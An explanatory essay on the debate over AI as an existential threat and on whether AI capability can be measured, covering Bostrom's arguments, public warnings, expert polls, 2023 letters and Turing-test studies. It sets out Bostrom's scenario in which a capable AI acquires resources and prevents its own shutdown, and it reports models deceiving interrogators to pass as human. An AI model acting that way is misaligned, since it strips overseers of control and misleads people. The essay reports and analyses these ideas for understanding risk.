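# The public debate over AI as a threat to humanity, and whether AI capability can be measured

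## What the debate is about and the terms it needs

The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to humanity is about existential risk, the risk that future AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since 2014, well-known scientists and entrepreneurs have warned of this risk, while others of equal standing have called the fear unfounded. There is also a more technical dispute over whether anyone can measure what an AI system can do. Liu and Shi (2015) claimed in *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* that the public debate is really about this technical dispute.

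Someone could be sure that AI is dangerous and think every existing test worthless, or trust the tests and see no danger in the results. But a high score can look like evidence that the danger is near, and a failure on an easy task can look like evidence that it is remote. So it matters how much of the argument for danger a measurement could confirm or refute, even in principle.

### The argument for danger

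The worry is about as old as the computer. In 1951 Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might outthink people, and that they would feel "greatly humbled" even if they could still cut its power at the right moments (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The statistician I. J. Good described how machines might come to do so in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Yet his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, provided it is docile enough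 to tell people how to keep it under control.

Much of the later argument is about that condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out why docility might fail, first in a short paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and then in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Brundage (2015), in a review, judged clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature. In its shortest form the argument runs:

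1. Machines may come to surpass human ability.
2. Their goals may differ from ours.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach after a shutdown.

A machine that was more capable than people and had the wrong goals would have reason to take what people depend on and to prevent them from stopping it. It might succeed because it was more capable.

Only the first premise is directly about capability, meaning what a system can do when it is set up and prompted to do its best. The claim about goals rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and that skill doesn't determine which ends a system pursues. A highly intelligent machine could have calculating digits of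 pi as its only goal. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it leaves open how likely companies are to build machines with bad goals. Bostrom thinks a simple, inhuman goal is probably easier to engineer than a humanlike one. A critic who expects deliberate design to produce decent goals can accept the thesis and dispute only that estimate.

The claim about resources and shutdown rests on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. A machine with a goal that extends into the future can do more towards it by continuing to run, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. For similar reasons, it would benefit from keeping its present goals intact, improving its thinking and technology, and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal may not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make 32 paperclips, makes them, and then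 spends further resources rechecking the count because nothing else it could do has a higher expected value. He accepts that a machine with no easy way to expand may gain too little from further resources to justify acquiring them, and that rivals of similar power complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet fully understands. The argument also assumes that the system pursues goals over time, which a system that answers questions well does not necessarily do.

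Capability still matters here, because a machine must be capable enough to see that resources would help it and to get them. A test of ability is therefore directly relevant to whether machines can surpass people and indirectly relevant to whether they could act on a reason to seize resources, but not to what their goals are.

### How far is "surpass"?

People in the debate use two terms for levels of AI capability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

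Both definitions leave details open, and writers fill them in differently. AGI could have to match average adults, trained professionals or the leading specialists in each field. "Most tasks" could mean school-type questions or months of paid work, and could include or exclude manual tasks. Good's machine has to beat everybody at everything intellectual. Bostrom's usual definition of superintelligence requires a large lead in virtually all domains, and he allows that a superintelligent agent may fall short of full instrumental rationality in some of them. These differences reflect a disagreement about the word "intelligence", which for some means skill at reaching goals, for others the ability to learn something new, and for others a long list of things done well. No experiment will settle which of these is correct, because the choice depends on what the definition is for. Two people may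 therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

Generality may also be the wrong thing to look at when judging risk. A system far better than any human at breaking into computers but hopeless at most office work would not be AGI under any of these interpretations, yet it could still do great damage.

### From a test score to harm

Suppose an AI model solves 80 of 100 hacking exercises. Getting from there to a judgement that the model endangers people takes a chain of inferences:

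score → capability → propensity → access and safeguards → harm

The first step is to infer a capability from the score, in this case whether a model that solves these exercises could break into a real company's network. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it. A model may have the capability but fail the test because the testers gave it poor tools, or lack it but pass because the answers were in its training data. The second step is to determine the model's propensity, which is what it tends to do without being asked. The third is to establish who can use the model, what it is connected to, which requests it refuses and who would notice an attack. The last is to estimate the harm from a successful attack, which may disrupt a company for an afternoon or shut down a hospital,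 depending on the target.

Even a perfect measure of AI capability would not establish how much risk AI poses. An examiner could test a locksmith on every lock in existence and still not know whether he will burgle your house, because that also depends on his character, whether he has your address, and your alarm and neighbours.

A measure of capability would still be useful. A low capability can rule out a particular route to harm, although a high capability cannot establish that harm will come that way. Someone who cannot pick locks, for example, will not get in by picking them. Ruling out a route works only if the test drew out the best the system could do. When a person misuses a model, the bad intention comes from the person, so the propensity that matters is the model's tendency to go along with the request.

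### Capability against propensity

Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, put the distinction informally: capability is what a system can do, propensity what it tends to do. They cite the European Union's code of practice for AI as one of several sources that point to propensities as something to evaluate. The two quantities also behave differently in a mathematical sense, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, worked out by starting from item response theory, the standard statistical model behind many human examinations. In that model the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly is

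$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the question and $a$ a number for how sharply the question separates strong from weak. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half. More ability always helps.

With a tendency, more does not always help. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless chooser takes the long shot, an overcautious one takes the certain $10, and both do worse than somebody in between. So they gave each question a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$ and multiplied two curves together:

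$$P = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency. $P$ is high between the limits and falls on either side. The factor $A$, with an adjustment to $a$ for narrow bands, raises the peak to 1. If the upper limit goes to infinity, more of the tendency never lowers $P$, and the model reduces to the ordinary ability model.

To test this, they prompted six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on four tendencies: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They used easy questions so that a lack of ability would not affect the answers. The method recovered how far the prompts had shifted each model. Tendencies estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on another, and ability and tendency together predicted success better than either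 did alone.

This is real progress, but it relies on multiple-choice questions and on tendencies that the experimenters instilled. Romero and colleagues have since extended the approach to 28 tendencies, some of which, such as the need for power and Machiavellianism, are much closer to Bostrom's concern. One language model wrote 8,376 questions, and another judged which strengths of the tendency would lead to the right choice on each question. On a seven-step scale, the second model's range matched the intended one exactly in 30.5% of cases and was within one step at both ends in 83.2%. The researchers point out that this checks the questions and does not estimate any AI system's propensity.

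Tests can also miss rare tendencies, however good their questions are. A single success can demonstrate a capability, but it may take many conversations to see a rare tendency even once. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 1,000 conversations would miss it about 99% of the time. In ten million conversations with the public, it would happen about 100 times.

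### Reliability and construct validity

A test score can misrepresent capability if the test lacks what psychologists call reliability or construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, so a bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too heavy every morning is reliable even though it is wrong. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its designers intend it to measure.

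Reliability is a practical worry for AI because a language model can answer the same question differently on a second run or after a slight rewording. Scores also depend partly on which questions the testers happen to choose. If the 100 hacking exercises are a random sample of all those the testers might have set, a score of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way, so a rival's 85% is weak evidence that the rival is better.

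Construct validity is harder to establish. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the classic account of it in 1955, for attributes such as personality that no one can check directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of its examples is an exam for pupils without calculators, which uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles awkward numbers. With 29 expert reviewers, the team examined 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare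 results. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, but the general picture would hold even with a good deal of such error.

One remedy is to pool many tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that the goal is a sound estimate of a capability such as mathematical reasoning, rather than reliable benchmarks, and that many flawed benchmarks may together supply one if researchers use the formal models of psychologists to combine the results. Pooling cancels errors that are independent of each other, but not an error that all the tests share, as they would if all their questions had leaked into the training data.

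### What kind of number a score is

Even a reliable and valid score may support less arithmetic than it seems to. From 1932, a 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and its members ended about as divided as they began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, argued that they were disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement", which covers several kinds of scale, three of which matter here.

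An ordinal scale gives only an order. School grades are an example, since an A is better than a B and a B is better than a C, but the two steps are not necessarily equal. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* therefore warns that something at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as something at 30. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and the first number is no longer double the second. A ratio scale has a true zero, and "twice" is meaningful only on this kind of scale. Kelvins start from absolute zero, and in kelvins the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the hotter object is about 10% hotter.

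"Twice as intelligent" would therefore need a ratio scale of intelligence, on which zero means no intelligence at all. A test score of zero means only that a pupil got no answers right, which is different from having no ability. If one pupil gets 80 of 100 questions right and another gets 40, the first score is twice the second. Adding 100 questions so easy that both pupils get them all right changes the scores to 180 and 140. The first is no longer twice the second, though neither pupil's ability has changed. A later table by Stevens, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, accordingly lists counts of things as a ratio scale and raw scores as an ordinal one.

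The first step of the danger argument, that machines will surpass people, is a claim about order. It needs only an ordinal scale, which is weaker than the scale needed to say "twice as capable". The claim of an intelligence explosion is about speed, so it needs a scale with equal intervals. If a system scores 10, 20 and 40 in successive years, its progress seems to be accelerating. Taking logarithms keeps the order but changes the scores to 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6, which rise steadily. An ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either series, so it can't show whether progress is accelerating.

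Not everyone accepts these rules. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who use the typology to decide which statistics are permissible ignore both the early criticisms of it and decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens himself was relaxed about the rules. He wrote that averaging ordinal scores is strictly improper but often gives useful results, and that intelligence tests work well enough without a definition of zero intelligence. The psychologist Joel Michell is stricter. In *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (2004), he argues that to measure something is to estimate its ratio to a unit. By that standard, even an accurate ranking of AI systems is not yet a measurement of their intelligence.

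## The warnings of 2014 to 2023 and the answers to them

The warnings that filled newspapers in 2014 were, in outline, more than sixty years old. In a 1951 lecture, Turing predicted that thinking machines would at some stage take control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to the modern worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a machine may act too fast for its operators to step in, so they should be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, replied in *Science* that a machine has no will and only works out the consequences of what people put into it. Sceptics have used versions of this answer ever since, but Wiener's worry applies even to a machine without a will if people specify its purpose badly.

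### Hawking, Musk and Gates

In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Stephen Hawking: Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent, a British newspaper. A Hollywood film about a superhuman machine was in cinemas, and they thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the idea as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They argued that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain does, and that progress could become explosive, as Good had described. People would prepare if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, yet there was little serious research on the risks of AI outside a few non-profit institutes.

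The argument from physics shows that superintelligence is possible, but not when it might be built. The four cited self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and telephone assistants such as Siri as signs of progress. None of these could do much beyond the task it was built for.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was blunter. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that October, he called AI the "biggest existential threat" and said that "we are summoning the demon", as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. He also wanted international regulation. His fuller wording, in Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), is more guarded. Answering a question from the audience, he said that if he had to guess at the biggest existential threat, it was probably AI.

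In December, Hawking was asked about his new speech software and replied with the most famous sentence of the period, reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." His reason was again that AI could improve itself, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not keep up. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who had built the chat program Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time", but thought nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

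Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also voiced concern about AI, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015 (Engadget, *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI*, 2015). In the exchange, which the science magazine Cosmos printed, Gates said he expected machines to take over many jobs first, without being superintelligent, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

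Gates gave an order of events and a rough interval. But in these remarks, neither he nor Musk nor Hawking gave a probability for the danger or named an observation that would show that it was near.

### The open letter of January 2015

The first collective statement was much milder. In early January 2015 about 70 researchers met in Puerto Rico at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks. The institute announced the resulting letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January (Galef, 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The letter recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It expressed the hope that AI might help to end disease and poverty. It did not mention extinction or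 superintelligence, or ask anybody to slow down. A longer research agenda attached to the letter did discuss the loss of control over superintelligent systems, as one topic among many.

On the news site CNET, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015) opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer" that could enslave humanity. An angry article in the magazine Popular Science, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), accused such reporters of lying. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University who had helped with the letter, told the magazine that he and his colleagues wanted to show the press that superintelligence was only one angle, and "not that big of a worry for us". Musk had just promised $10 million for the institute's research grants, and in announcing the gift he spoke of scenarios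 from which civilisation would not recover. The magazine then had to add a correction, in which the author conceded that he had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

So signing this letter is poor evidence of what a person feared. Musk, Hawking and Bostrom signed it, but so did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. LeCun and Etzioni both became prominent critics of the warnings.

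### What the sceptics denied

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks told readers to relax. He thought the alarm came from misunderstanding recent progress and how far researchers were from a machine with intentions of its own, kindly or malevolent. He expected no malevolent AI for at least a few hundred years. His main reason, quoted in the blog post *Some AI items* (2014), was that deep learning, the method behind most recent advances, provided only a part of intelligence. It let a machine recognise a cat or predict that a jet engine part was about to fail, but Brooks argued that faster computers alone would not turn it into human-level intelligence.

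Selman also pointed out that machines can solve many problems in principle but not in practice, because the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra variable doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables. He therefore doubted that more hardware would cause a sudden explosion of ability, and he suspected that there might be fundamental barriers to computers becoming great programmers or mathematicians. His doubt about programming and mathematics now looks wrong. His point about exponential growth still holds for exact solutions to the hardest problems, but it doesn't show that machines must stop at the human level, since people don't solve those problems exactly either.

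Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no realistic path to such a danger from the systems that he and his colleagues were building. He compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, which might be a terrible problem in a few hundred years but would not be productive to work on now. This comparison is the best-known part of his answer, and a forum post titled *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) quotes it at length. He repeated the comparison in 2016 and named lost jobs as the thing to worry about, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

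Even if Ng was right that the danger was far off, he could be wrong that early work on it was useless. Whether such work is wasted depends on how far off the danger is compared with how long preparation takes, and nobody knew how long preparation would take. Russell later compared AI development instead to a project to move all of humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe or eat there. His comparison assumes that companies are already building the machine in question, which Ng denied. It also doesn't answer a stronger form of Ng's view, that safety research on a machine nobody yet knows how to build may turn out to be about the wrong machine.

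Etzioni and LeCun argued that AI could become very intelligent, whether soon or much later, without choosing its own goals or wanting to dominate people. In a December 2014 essay, Etzioni wrote that the frightening picture of AI confuses intelligence with autonomy. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, which LeCun wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for Scientific American in 2019, argues that people want to dominate each other because they descend from social animals for which dominance was an advantage. AI has no such ancestry, they argued, so it will not have this urge unless somebody builds it in.

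This answers the films well but is weaker against Bostrom, whose argument about shutdown does not assume any wish for power. Russell made that point to LeCun in an online exchange that autumn, saying that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee can't fetch it once it is switched off. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. By then their argument had moved from the evolution of primates to whether engineers can write adequate safeguards and whether companies will use them.

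### Polls of the experts

With experts on both sides, several people tried surveying them. In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom polled four groups: participants in two sets of conferences (one on the philosophy of AI, one on artificial general intelligence), members of the Greek AI society, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of machines reaching that level. On average, respondents gave an 18% probability that the long-run effect on humanity would fall into the worst category, which included existential catastrophe.

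Only 170 of the 549 people answered. Of those, 115 came from the two conference groups, whose members had chosen to spend time on these questions. The most-cited authors gave the worst outcome an average probability of 8%, less than half the overall figure. But that average comes from only 29 people.

Etzioni thought that this sample had misled the public. In March 2016 he put a single question to the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society that elects distinguished researchers. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. Of 193 fellows, 80 replied:

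| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and reported in MIT Technology Review that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. His headline was that the experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine that he had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat, and that a person may expect something in 30 years and be very worried about it. Russell, one of the 80 respondents, had himself ticked "more than 25 years". They were right, and the two polls hardly conflict anyway. Someone who shared the median view in Müller and Bostrom's poll, that human-level machines would arrive around 2040 and superintelligence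 probably within the following 30 years, would also have ticked "more than 25 years" in 2016. The main difference is that a quarter of the fellows said "never", while few of Müller and Bostrom's respondents did, though they had the same option. Later surveys reached thousands of researchers, but a larger sample does not fix problems with the wording of the questions.

### The letters of 2023

The argument revived after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now said 20 or fewer.

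About a week after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning. They called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Their reasons ranged from machine-made propaganda and job losses to the loss of control over civilisation.

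The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" did not specify a unit of power. A laboratory training a model that wrote better programs than GPT-4 but knew less chemistry could not have told from the letter whether it had to stop. Even ranking models requires combining abilities such as programming and chemistry, and different combinations can produce different rankings. Timing was also a problem, because a laboratory learns what a model can do only after training at least part of it. The institute later suggested training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a stand-in. Compute is easy to count beforehand, but it measures an input rather than an ability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter missed "most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

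No general pause followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction by AI, thought six months was far too short. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the social harms of AI, thought the signatories had amplified science fiction at the expense of people AI was already harming.

On 30 May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, sought wider agreement with a single sentence. Its *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did more than 100 other professors of AI and the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Gates, who had declined to sign the pause letter, also signed.

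The signatures made it much harder to claim that only people outside the field were worried. But the statement gives no probability or date. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, because even that risk would be appalling, and so could someone who puts it at 50%.

The Munk Debate in Toronto three weeks later had the same weakness. Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% afterwards, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%. The sceptics won under the rules because they had gained votes, but the small net shift mainly shows that two hours of argument by well-informed people moved very few listeners. Nobody had defined how large a chance counts as "a threat", so two people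 with the same estimate of the danger could vote on opposite sides.

### Did the companies have something to gain?

Critics of the 2023 statement pointed out that some of its signatories were building the systems it warned about and raising billions to build more. Saying that a company's product might end the world implies that the product is powerful, which can help the company attract investors. Regulation may help it too. Two weeks before he signed, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, and a large company can bear the cost of a licence more easily than a small rival. In June 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften parts of the EU's planned AI law. Musk signed the call for a pause in the same month he incorporated his own AI company.

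On the other side, the argument that AI threatens humanity is older than the companies, and Turing, Wiener, Good and Hawking had no AI products to sell. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks. A six-month pause would have hurt the leading companies most. The warnings also may not have brought in the money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then increased the worry.

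Commercial interest could also have swayed the sceptics. Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook when they made their best-known replies, and Brooks ran a company that sold robots, so all three had reasons to want the public not to worry about AI.

The companies asked for licences for future models and lighter duties on present ones. Self-interest seems to explain these requests better than it explains why the companies' leaders believed in the danger. It is a good reason to give a chief executive's signature little weight, but professors signed too, and the signers' motives have no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

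### Did the warnings distract from present harms?

Gebru's complaint became a general objection to talk of extinction. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the critics, quotes a 2023 Nature editorial's advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These present harms include biased decisions by algorithms, deepfake pornography, misinformation and lost jobs.

The charge is partly a claim about how people think, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that part in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants, all in the United States except for 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read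 about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep their tone consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised the perceived capability of AI to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They do not seem to have crowded out other worries. In the first experiment, the perceived capability of AI to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points, and in every group of the third, participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

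One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments, and they corrected for the number because several of so many tests will look significant by luck alone. After the correction, this result just missed the usual threshold (P = 0.051, against 0.05). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Ratings there rose by 0.11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The true effect in that experiment probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, as calculated from the published P value, so a large distraction effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible. The researchers' wording in the body of the paper, "no consistent evidence" of distraction,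 is a better summary than their title.

Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is odd. Either they did not really picture extinction, or the scale, which stops at ten, left them no room to rate it higher. So the impact question may lack construct validity.

The experiments also recorded what members of the public felt a few minutes after reading headlines, whereas the more serious form of the charge is about institutions, where ministers' time and research funders' money are limited. In late 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and a critic could reasonably ask what else its officials would have done with the time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether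 distraction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

To show this kind of distraction, a critic would have to establish that a supposed effect, such as hype or the prominence of technology executives, is real, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it led people to neglect present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers these three points in turn for each effect. Comparing budgets or parliamentary time before and after 2023 could test the last two. Until someone makes that comparison, the charge that institutions were distracted is plausible but unproven.

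### What a capability measure could settle

A measure of capability could most directly test the claims Brooks and Ng made about how far AI was from being dangerous. It would have to track systems over many years on a scale with roughly equal steps, and somebody would have to say in advance which point on the scale counts as dangerous. Without such a scale and an agreed danger point, one side can read every new result as a step toward danger and the other can call it one more narrow skill. A measure would also have helped the pause letter, which needed a threshold that laboratories could identify. It could have defined that threshold, but it could not have shown that GPT-4 was the right place to set it.

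A capability measure can only partly test Ng's other claim, that early work is wasted. It may indicate how much time is left, but not how much time safety research needs. The charges of self-interest and distraction are about people and institutions, so the evidence on them has to come from lobbying records, budgets and experiments like Hoes and Gilardi's in Zurich.

LeCun and Russell both expect machines to surpass people eventually, but they disagree about what such machines will be built to pursue and whether the safeguards will hold. Liu and Shi's claim that the public debate is really about measurement therefore fits Brooks much better than LeCun, who could accept any capability score and still see no reason for alarm.

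## The Turing test and an IQ test for machines

Before Liu and Shi, Turing (1950) also hoped that a test could settle an argument about machines. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* begins with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaces it with a game. Turing thought it would be absurd to answer the question by looking at how people use the words "machine" and "think", because that would amount to an opinion poll. In the game, now known as the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

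Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. A machine that just met this prediction would pass for the human in 30% of games. This is an easier target than parity, where interrogators do no better than chance and the machine passes in half the games.

### A machine that passed

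The first convincing results came from a simpler version of the test with one witness at a time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that after five minutes people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real humans and 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chat program from the 1960s. These figures are hard to interpret because a trusting judge can call every witness human, which is impossible in Turing's version, where the judge has to choose between two.

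The same two cognitive scientists then ran that version and reported it in a preprint, Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The peer-reviewed account is Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes and then chose one as the human. Some of the language models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator, with some background information. Others also received a persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose the machine at these rates:

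| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona clearly passed, but the case for Llama, a model from Meta, is weaker. Among the undergraduates, Llama won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate of about 36% to 55%, so those interrogators may have done better than chance at spotting it. Even without a persona, both models beat Turing's 30% overall. ELIZA came within three percentage points of that figure among the online workers, which suggests Turing set the threshold low.

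Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests that they could tell the two witnesses apart to some extent but were usually wrong about which one was human. The results therefore depend on what interrogators expect a human to be like, as well as on the machine.

Most interrogators also asked little that would reveal intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were the witness's writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). One of the more accurate reasons was that a witness did not know something any AI should know. To pass, a model therefore has to hide some of what it knows, which is a strange requirement for a test of intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen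 says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. They used the newer GPT-5 because OpenAI had by then withdrawn GPT-4.5. According to UC San Diego, models also passed in the longer conversations.

Passing the test showed one capability relevant to harm. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", and a program that can pose as a person for 15 minutes is useful to a fraudster, although in this experiment a person had to supply the persona. But small talk gives almost no evidence about the abilities in Bostrom's argument, such as making long plans, acquiring resources and preventing a shutdown. Failing the test would not have shown that a system was safe, because a system that could take over a power grid but didn't write like a person would lose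 nearly every game.

### Liu and Shi's scale

Years before any language model passed the Turing test, Liu and Shi objected that it depends too much on the judges and doesn't measure what fraction of human intelligence a machine has reached or how quickly the gap is closing. They attributed the controversy that Hawking and Gates had helped start to the lack of such a measure, and proposed an intelligence test that both people and machines could take to provide one.

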